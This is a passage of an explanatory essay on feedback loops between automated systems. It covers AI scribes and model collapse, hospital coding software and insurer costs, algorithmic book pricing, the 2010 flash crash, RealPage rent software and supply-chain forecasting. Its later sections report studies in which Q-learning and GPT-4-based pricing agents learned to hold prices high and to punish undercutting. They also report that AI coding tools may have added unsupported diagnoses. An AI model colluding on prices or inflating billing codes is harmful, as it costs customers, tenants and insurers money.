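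These are estimates from memory, and doctors can't report errors they didn't notice. Evidence from older speech-recognition software suggests that they do miss some. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (Togunwa and Platt, 2026) reports that this software got 7–10% of words wrong, and that some clinically significant errors remained after doctors had reviewed the notes.

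The errors also affect some patients more than others. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 38% of users saw more errors when several people were in the room, and 31% when the patient's first language wasn't English. Togunwa and Platt cite a study in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. Models trained on the notes would therefore have worse data about these patients.

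One doctor in the survey complained that the scribe "makes every consult look the same". Togunwa and Platt similarly suspect that AI errors are more uniform than human ones. This matters for training because the unrelated mistakes of a thousand doctors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but a scribe that always omits the same kind of detail biases the whole dataset in one direction.

### Models trained on AI-written records

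*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, January 2026) tested what happens when medical models learn from records that earlier models wrote. The study analysed more than 800,000 synthetic data points, including clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-ray images.

For the notes, the researchers first trained a language model on real records and had it write a synthetic set. They then returned to the original pretrained model, trained it only on the synthetic set and had it write the next one. They did this for four generations. Because they started from the original model each time, no model had more training than another, so any decline had to come from the data.

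In an experiment with 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Most of the remaining diagnoses were common ones, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

Another experiment is closer to a scribe's work because the model received new information about real patients. In every generation, the model was given 9,781 real chest X-rays, but it learned to describe them from the previous generation's reports. By the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of its reports were unique. The share that gave false reassurance, reporting no acute findings when the X-ray showed serious disease, rose from 13% to 40%. Using real X-rays did not prevent these problems because training rewarded the model for repeating the previous generation's reports.

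The study's abstract also lists pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) among the findings that vanished, but the results conflict. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the last model reported it in 95% of all images, although it also called 95% of all images normal. The second count may have included phrases such as "no pneumothorax", which are common in normal reports.

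He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 hospital discharge summaries until they were fit for use. The summaries came from four successive models, and only the first was trained on real summaries. The physicians rewrote 57% of the first model's text, 65% of the second's and about 88% of the text from the last two. He and colleagues conclude that AI-written documents become clinically useless after two generations of training on synthetic text. But even the first model's summaries needed more than half their text rewritten, so their quality was much lower than that of the scribes' notes in the British survey seems to be.

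All these results depend on the absence of mandatory human verification. Nobody corrected the synthetic records before the next model learned from them, whereas a signed scribe note usually contains some of the doctor's corrections. He and colleagues argue that voluntary review will fail because busy doctors will let fluent but wrong text through. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the two physicians were told to fix the summaries, and they rewrote nearly everything the worst models produced.

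Mixing in real data helped a great deal, as measured by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 reports per generation, perplexity on real reports rose from about 5 to 212 after four generations without real data. It rose only to about 8 when a quarter of each generation's training data was real, and to about 6 when three quarters was. Using up to five times as much synthetic data resulted in a higher perplexity of 347.

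The models' own writing recovered less, and they still used only 43 different words when a quarter of the data was real. Selecting the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones raised this to 93. He and colleagues suggest that at least 50–75% of the data may need to be real, though they expect the share to vary by use.

Without real data, the last model's perplexity on its own text was 1.08, meaning it predicted each next word with near certainty. A hospital that tested such a model on recent AI-written notes would see excellent results and could easily miss the decline.

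### Model collapse and the effect of real data

Researchers usually call this kind of decline *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024, and others have since worked out when it can be avoided.

When models are trained on reports written by earlier models, rare findings can disappear, partly by chance. Suppose a finding appears in one of every 1,000 real reports, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new reports. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the finding. In that case, a successor trained only on those reports won't learn about it, and neither will later models trained the same way. The chance that the finding has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and 69% after four. A finding ten times as common has only about a 2% chance of disappearing within four generations.

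The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to 200 even though each generation of models had more than 200,000 reports to learn from, so chance alone can't explain the loss. The models must also have favoured common phrases over rare ones, so each generation learned from text in which rare phrases were scarcer than before.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can prevent collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In the example, the one real report with the rare finding would stay in the training data. After four batches of 1,000 synthetic reports, the finding would still appear in at least one in 5,000 reports, and on average in one in 1,000.

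Hardt reaches a similar conclusion in his 2026 analysis of retraining, where real data act as the stable signal. Let P\* be the real distribution of text, P(t) the current model's distribution and λ the synthetic share of the next training set. If each model reproduces its training data exactly, then

P(t+1) = (1 − λ) P\* + λ P(t)

This recursion has the same form as the one for the video platform, with λ as the feedback coefficient, so each round multiplies the gap between the model and reality by λ. With 25% real data, λ is 0.75, and about 6% of the original gap remains after ten rounds. The gap still shrinks toward zero if the share of real data falls over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite.

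Hardt also analyses what happens when developers keep all their old data. This slows recovery from a bad start, because the early model's text stays in the pool. If half of the data added in each round is real, shrinking the gap tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. Keeping old data is therefore most useful when the oldest data is good.

This analysis leaves out what causes collapse in the first place. With no real data at all, λ is 1 and Hardt's model simply stays where it is, because he assumes that nothing gets lost between one generation and the next. Adding a small loss changes the result. Suppose patients mention breathlessness in 20% of visits, and each generation of scribe records it one percentage point less often than the notes it learned from. If 75% of the notes come from scribes, the recorded rate settles at 17%, because

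0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × (17% − 1%) = 17%

In general, a loss of e per generation leaves a permanent gap of λe/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of notes written by scribes. With 90% of notes from scribes, the recorded rate would settle at 11%. Real data stop the error from growing without limit but don't remove it. Doctors reduce it further when they correct the notes. If they restored half of the omissions before signing, the rate with 75% scribe notes would settle at 18.5% instead of 17%.

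Nobody seems to have shown that AI-written notes have made a medical model in use less accurate. Togunwa and Platt write that few studies have examined how AI scribes affect the models that read their notes. He et al. acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in real hospitals than in their experiment.

### The $942 million estimate

There is much more evidence that billing codes have changed. American insurers usually pay for a hospital admission according to its *diagnosis-related group*, a category with a set price. Bowel surgery with complications costs the insurer more than the same surgery without them. A secondary diagnosis such as anaemia can be enough to move a patient into the more expensive group.

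In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 health insurers, estimated that more complex coding had cost its members an extra $942 million in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs, Blue Cross insurers say*, reports that secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and of acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, without a rise in blood transfusions.

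The association attributes the rise to AI. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's argument that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software to find. If so, coding software could also pick up changes in those values caused by other systems. For example, staff may give a patient fluid after a kidney alert. The fluid could lower the patient's haemoglobin reading, as it does creatinine, and lead the coding software to propose a diagnosis of anaemia.

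The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess the tools. A month earlier, AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had explained that hospital patients are sicker because they are older and have more chronic disease, and because simpler treatments have moved out of hospital wards. As evidence, it cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But that index averages the payment weights of hospitals' billing groups, so heavier coding would raise it as well.

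### Overcoding or better records?

An earlier study for the insurers, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where coding changed most, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. At the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

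The cost estimate compares actual spending with what insurers would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its earlier level. This removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts every increase in complexity as a change in coding, including any increase that came from sicker patients.

They therefore looked for diagnoses without matching treatment. Their main example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. The table shows the percentage of maternity admissions with an anaemia code and the percentage with a transfusion. The last row, calculated from the others, gives the number of transfusions per 100 anaemia codes.

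| | Hospitals where anaemia codes rose by more than 30%, 2022 | The same hospitals, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | The same hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Transfusions per 100 codes | 20 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Companies that sell coding software say it corrects years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The table gives this some support, since the hospitals with the large increase started at about half the rate of the others and may have been missing real cases. Transfusions are also an incomplete test, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron. But these hospitals reached a rate of 12.3%, compared with about 8% at the others, and catching up cannot easily explain that difference.

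The strongest evidence of overcoding is one insurer's audit of a hospital group where anaemia codes had risen unusually sharply, from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical, at most 4.7% of admissions involved real anaemia, so the group may have missed some cases before, but most of the new codes were wrong. Wennberg and colleagues don't say how many cases the insurer checked, and results from such an extreme group don't show what happened elsewhere.

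A diagnosis can be medically correct but not belong on the bill. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* explains that the coding rules require a secondary diagnosis to affect the patient's care, for instance by requiring a doctor to evaluate it. Software that turns every abnormal laboratory value into a diagnosis could break this rule even if every diagnosis were correct. But an evaluation can justify a code even if no treatment follows, so a lack of treatment doesn't prove that a code is improper.

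### Did AI cause the change?

Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI. They inferred its role from timing, since codes rose while hospitals were adopting scribes and coding software, and they listed vendor press releases as examples. But they also cited research that found similar increases between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI. In one survey they cited, nearly a third of American hospitals used generative AI in 2024, so many of them were probably outside the tenth with the sharpest rise.

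Razia Hashmi, vice president of clinical affairs at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, acknowledges that correct coding may explain part of the divergence between similar hospitals, but she considers it more likely that technology has enabled overcoding (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more for similar care*).

BCBSA's March and September estimates can't be added together or used to show a trend, because they differ in scope and partly overlap in time. In March, BCBSA linked AI-enabled coding to about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide, of which $663 million was for hospital admissions and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. HFMA (2026), an association for healthcare finance staff, reports that these figures cover the three years to March 2025. The September estimate covers only admissions paid for by BCBSA's own members.

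Evidence from individual deployments ties the change more closely to AI. In October 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, published a report on AI in healthcare. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, describes its finding that after AI scribes were introduced, visits billed at the highest level of complexity (level 5) rose by 5%, level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7%, and billing rose by an average of $1,004 per doctor per month. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, attributes the $1,004 figure to a single health system. The increase amounts to about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 per clinician that one vendor advertises, according to Wennberg and colleagues.

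An increase in billing after a hospital introduces an AI scribe is better evidence of the scribe's effect than a national trend, but it doesn't show that the new bills are wrong. A doctor who discussed four problems but used to write down only two would bill more with a scribe that recorded all four. To tell whether scribes are adding errors or recording work that doctors used to leave out, researchers could compare hospitals that introduced the software at different times and have independent doctors check random samples of charts from before and after.

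The institute's report is mostly about incentives. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) summarises its argument that AI has spread fastest where it fits a system that pays for each service. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, told Owens that administrative tools "are not regulated, and they can make money" for those who adopt them. A hospital has this incentive whether the extra codes are right or wrong, so it has little financial reason to check them.

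### When the insurer's software reads the codes

Insurers increasingly use software to review claims. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents hospitals, says some insurers run "downcoding" programs that automatically pay less for complex care without anyone reading the medical notes. Hospitals then have to appeal. The AHA says insurers often reverse their own decisions, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

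An automated rule of this kind can reject correct codes along with wrong ones. Suppose 12 of 100 patients have anaemia, and human coders used to record six of them. New software records all 12, plus eight patients who don't have it. The insurer sees the number of codes rise from six to 20 and can't tell from the claims that six of the 14 new ones are corrections. If its program rejects every second anaemia code, it will reject about six correct codes and four wrong ones. The six wrongful rejections are passed-on errors, because the hospital's software made the insurer distrust the code in general.

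If the hospital then adjusts its software to produce codes more likely to pass review, the chain becomes a feedback loop. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes how hospitals and insurers had both hoped AI would reduce administrative waste. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) calls the result an arms race and leaves open whether it will lower spending. There seems to be no public evidence that either side trains its models on the other's decisions.

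Insurers can also benefit from complex codes. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover older Americans, and it pays more for members whose diagnosis codes give them a higher risk score. A formula uses these codes to predict costs, so a wrong code changes what the government pays. AHA cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

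Clinical risk models also use diagnosis codes, and the maternity figures show how their predictions could go wrong. In the hospitals where anaemia codes rose most, there was one transfusion for every five codes in 2022 and one for every ten in 2025. A model trained on the 2022 codes to predict transfusions would have predicted about twice as many in 2025 as took place. This would have happened even if every new code were correct, because the code had come to include milder cases. As with the blood-culture orders, retraining could only adjust the model to the new average. The billing studies did not examine whether any clinical model was affected.

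## Prices set by algorithms that read one another's prices and trades

In hospitals and billing departments, a person usually acts on one system's output before another system reads the result. Pricing and trading programs often respond to one another's prices and trades with no person in between, sometimes within a day and sometimes within a thousandth of a second.

### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he tracked the rising prices of the two new copies until he could work out the rules that set them.

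Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy listed at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give about $23.7 million, almost exactly the peak he recorded on 18 April.

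In the table, bordeebook's copy starts at an invented price of $100. The last two columns show what would have happened if profnath had undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%.

| Round | profnath, actual rule | bordeebook, actual rule | profnath, undercutting by 22% | bordeebook, same rule as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 | $78.00 | $99.11 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 | $77.30 | $98.22 |
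| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 | $76.61 | $97.34 |
| 4 | $203.73 | $258.86 | $75.93 | $96.47 |
| 5 | $258.42 | $328.35 | $75.25 | $95.61 |

The growth stops when the product of the two multipliers is 1 or less. (These multipliers are the two pass-throughs of a loop in the matrix of effects.) With bordeebook's rule unchanged, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by at least 21.3%. With profnath's rule unchanged, bordeebook could have charged at most 0.17% more than profnath. Either seller could also have stopped the growth by basing its price on a number from outside the loop. If bordeebook had charged 1.27 times the price of the cheapest used copy, its price would have stayed at about $45, with profnath's a few cents lower.

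Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have it and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, which would explain why it always charged more. Neither program learned anything, and each applied its rule correctly.

Buyers could not bring the prices down by refusing to pay, because neither rule took sales into account. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, 1.27 times as much. Eisen concludes that somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's rule was evidently still running, so if profnath had gone back to its old rule, prices would have reached $23 million again in about 51 rounds.

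### A selling program that followed trading volume

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them within the next 15 minutes. No news explained it. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on this "flash crash" that autumn. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash*.

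A large mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long it took.

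High trading volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. According to the joint report, between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total, while reducing their holdings by about 2,000. In 14 seconds shortly before the low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing the same ones back and forth, and added only about 200 to their holdings. The report argues that the selling program responded to this volume by selling faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

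An example with invented numbers shows how strong such a loop could be. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. If each contract it sells changes hands once, its sales settle at 989 a minute. If fast traders resell each contract so that it changes hands six times, every 100 extra contracts the program sells add 600 to that minute's volume and 54 to its sales in the next minute. Its sales then settle at 1,957 a minute. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the program's sales would keep growing until it had sold the whole order.

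The feedback loop must have been weaker in practice than the rule implies. If 140,000 contracts were a third of the volume between 2:41 and 2:44, the program needed to sell about 38,000 in those three minutes to meet its 9% target. But it sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45, so it fell well short of the target when trading was heaviest.

Other programs spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the share markets in New York. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier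 level by 3:08.

Many individual shares fell further after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) recounts that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

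### Disputes about the cause

The selling program used a fixed rule, as the two booksellers did. The fast traders' programs are secret, so nobody outside the firms knows exactly how they worked, but none of the main explanations depends on their having learned from data.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified every account trading E-minis. They found that the fast traders' trading followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale. These findings suggest that the fast traders traded as usual and couldn't absorb such a large order. The study's findings match the joint report's, but they aren't independent support, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study.

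In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, the finance researcher Bart Yueshen argues that the fund company was a victim of the crash, and says the crash's true cause is still unknown. He and Albert Menkveld found that prices for the same share on different exchanges drifted apart shortly before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first also crashed first. The fund company sold most of its contracts after this breakdown. At one point E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, and the company lost an estimated $99–230 million by trading at such prices.

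*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) explains that in normal times, arbitrageurs connect a large seller to buyers in other markets. When a price falls by mistake, arbitrage passes part of the fall on to other markets and makes it smaller by bringing in their buyers. When arbitrage stops, the seller has only local buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen call the evidence for this explanation "suggestive" in their own paper.

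The US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who placed large sell orders that he allegedly meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of orders, millisecond by millisecond, and concluded that Sarao's were very unlikely to have caused the crash because they were too far from the current price. Imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had almost no relation to later prices. The data fit the joint report's explanation better.

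Aldrich and colleagues also found that some trades in SPY reached the public price feed later and later as the crash began, which the report had missed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label these trades as late, and the recovery began almost at once. Programs that relied on the feed may have treated old prices as current and so withdrawn. But the heavy trading could equally have caused the delay, and they call this finding preliminary.

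Whatever began the fall, prices could recover because investors had independent reasons to think that Accenture was worth about $40 and could profit by buying it for less. The pause gave them time to do so. The booksellers' programs had no independent estimate of value, and their prices rose until a person stepped in.

### How one lease affects the next recommendation

Rental pricing software gives landlords a recommended rent for each apartment. The largest American supplier is RealPage. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords. The data included applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, which RealPage drew from the software that landlords use to run their buildings.

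Suppose RealPage's software recommends a rent of $2,000 for an apartment, the landlord accepts and a tenant signs. The signed lease goes into RealPage's data and can affect the recommendation for a competing building. When a tenant signs there too, that lease can affect the first landlord's next recommendation, creating a feedback loop even if the landlords never speak to each other.

A loop of this kind can spread ordinary mistakes. In a hypothetical case with two buildings, each building's recommended rent rises by 50 cents for every dollar increase in the other's. If the software overestimates demand at the first building and adds $60 to its recommended rent, the errors settle at $80 for the first building and $40 for the second.

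The government alleged that RealPage's software also had a built-in upward bias, because its recommendations could not go below a floor based on competitors' rents but could exceed the matching ceiling. In an invented example, rents average $2,000 and the floor is 2% below the average. The software calculates a rent for each building from that building's own demand, and gets $1,900 for half of the buildings and $2,100 for the other half. The floor raises the low figures to $1,960 while the high ones stay at $2,100, so the new average is $2,030. The floor then rises with the average, which reaches about $2,045 in the next round and settles near $2,059, about 3% above where it started. Without the floor, the errors in the low and high figures would have cancelled out.

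Unlike the booksellers' rules, RealPage's software responds to customers. If rents are too high, apartments stand empty and the recommendations should fall. This check is weaker when tenants have few alternatives. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. Many competing apartments were therefore priced without it, though the share using it may be higher in the neighbourhood where a tenant is looking.

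### How much did the software raise rents?

A rent increase after a landlord adopts pricing software doesn't prove coordination, because the landlord may have been charging too little before. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) tried to separate the two explanations in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They found that rents in buildings with pricing software rose more than rents in other buildings when demand was strong and fell more when it was weak, a pattern that better information alone could explain.

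Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how readily tenants move between buildings. From this, they calculated the rents landlords would set if each considered only its own profit, and the rents landlords would set if those using the same software also considered one another's profits. The actual rents fitted the second case better. They put the effect at about $25 a month per apartment.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that coordination cost tenants in apartments with algorithmic pricing an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both figures depend on estimates of how tenants choose apartments. If tenants are less willing to move than the researchers think, landlords setting rents independently would also charge high rents, and less of the rent would be due to coordination. The studies are the best available evidence that the software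 raised rents, but their estimates range from $25 to $70 a month, so the amount is uncertain.

### The cases against RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The federal government settled with RealPage that November without requiring it to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The court approved the settlement on 18 May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

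Under the settlement, the software can generally use only the landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force, but most of the models can't train on rents at all. Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, which addresses the floor and ceiling. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

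These rules remove the fast, private route by which errors can spread between competing buildings. Errors can still spread more slowly, because last year's occupancy and renewals reflect last year's recommendations. They can also spread through advertised rents, which the software can still read, just as the booksellers' loop used only public prices.

Several states are continuing their own claims. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that a court refused in the autumn to dismiss the case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters' class actions against RealPage and dozens of landlords ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court in Tennessee approved in October. The defendants in that case deny wrongdoing,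 and the official settlement website, run by Angeion Group, says the court has not decided who is right.

### Programs that learn to charge high prices

The government accused RealPage of designing its software to align rents. Economists have also asked whether separate programs could learn to keep prices high when nobody designs them to. The best-known study is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated two firms selling similar products.

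Each firm's program used *Q-learning*, a simple trial-and-error learning method. The program keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices that the two firms could have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the current and future profit from charging that price after that combination. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one, less often as time goes on. After each round it adjusts the estimate for the price it chose. The programs don't communicate, and nobody tells them how demand works or that they have a rival.

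In the main version, each unit costs 1 to make. Two firms that each maximised their own profit one round at a time would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The programs learned to charge prices between these two, and their profits were typically 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices are hard to sustain because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 0.34 a round. A firm that undercuts would earn 0.41 for one round, a gain of about 0.07. If its rival then responds and both charge the competitive price, each earns only 0.22. A single round at that price costs the undercutter about 0.12, which is more than it gained.

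Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to respond in this way. After training, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to roughly their earlier levels. When the researchers reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits, which makes retaliation a weaker threat, prices were closer to the competitive level. The programs had therefore learned behavior that works like an agreement to keep prices high.

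It is much less clear whether this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take many centuries at one price change a day. Demand stayed the same, no new firm could enter, and both firms used the same method. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones.

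The way pricing programs learn also strongly affects the prices they set. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. The first kind settled on high prices, while the second came much closer to competitive ones. An ordinary company that knows it would sell more at a lower price has some of the information the first kind lacked.

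Some evidence from real markets comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). They had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. Software that merely helped each station understand its customers should also have helped a lone adopter, so this pattern suggests weaker competition. It doesn't show whether the programs had learned to retaliate.

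### Telling a mistake from coordination

Suppose two programs both charge $12 for something that would cost $10 in a competitive market. Each reads the other's $12 and keeps its own price. The price records would look the same whether the programs had learned that undercutting brings retaliation or each had tried $10 a few times early on, had bad luck with sales and never tried it again.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that pricing programs can end up with high prices because they explored too little, not because they learned a clever strategy. Forcing one program to cut its price helps distinguish the two cases. If the other program retaliates, the high price depends on a threat. If it doesn't, and the cut raises the first program's profits, that program's high price was a mistake.

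*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports both mechanisms in one simulated financial market. Several trading programs receive information about what an asset is worth. They earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, because heavy trading reveals the information through the price. In some conditions, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish any price movement that suggested one of them had traded more. In others, chance losses taught them to avoid heavy trading permanently. Because they all learned with the same bias, they all became too cautious, and this shared error earned them more than competing would have.

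An error can therefore be profitable, so profit alone doesn't prove coordination. A lack of profit is more informative. Nobody bought the $23 million book, and the fund company lost money in the flash crash, so neither looks like a successful scheme. Landlords did collect the higher rents, so they had little reason to look for an error in the software.

A seller that discovers its high price is a costly mistake will want to correct it, and a competitor can profit from exposing the mistake. But if high prices are profitable for everyone who sets them, the pressure to lower them has to come from customers who can buy elsewhere, new competitors or the law.

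### Language models as sellers and traders

Large language models already have knowledge of markets from their training, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put programs based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in a simulated market similar to that of Calvano and colleagues. The programs reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions included nothing about cooperating.

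Small changes in those instructions affected prices, which were lower when the text included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. The written reasoning of the models that charged more also showed more concern about starting a price war. Two companies could therefore end up with high prices because of how their employees happened to word a prompt. The simulated customers bought less when prices were high, but no new seller could enter the market to take advantage.

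Trading experiments have had more reassuring results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a type of laboratory market where people often produce price bubbles. The models mostly traded close to the asset's fundamental value and produced only weak bubbles. But traders in such experiments know what the asset pays, so they can calculate its value without relying on the market price. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market with more varied traders. The models followed whatever strategy their instructions described, whether buying undervalued shares or chasing rising prices, and the market produced both bubbles and accurate prices.

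In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether AI traders would copy one another by repeating a herding experiment that earlier researchers had run with professional traders. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have done. The language models relied more on their own clues than the professionals had and were less likely to follow the crowd. By explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit, Hansen and Lee could get them to herd in situations where herding was profitable.

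The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that if many firms use the same few models or data sources, they may take similar positions and then sell at the same time. The selling would stem from a shared error, and the resulting fall in prices could spread that error to firms that use different models. The Bank also says a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It presents both as risks to prepare for, not as events it has observed.

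The experiments leave out much that would matter in such a crisis, including borrowed money that traders must repay when prices fall. A fund that has borrowed may have to sell an asset even if its model correctly calculates that the asset is underpriced. Arbitrage would then be weakest when the price was furthest from the asset's value.

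## Orders, forecasts and routes that distort demand data

A factory that makes nappies receives orders from wholesalers, who receive orders from shops, so it doesn't see what parents buy. Every order combines what customers bought with a forecast of what they will buy next. A forecasting system at the factory that treats orders as demand is therefore learning partly from other companies' forecasts.

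Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed the effect with Pampers. Consumers bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders varied a good deal and wholesalers' orders varied even more. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, credit these executives with the name *bullwhip effect* for orders that vary more at each step away from the customer. (Supply-chain researchers call the factory end "upstream", although orders travel from the shop to the factory and carry their errors with them.)

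### Why orders vary more than sales

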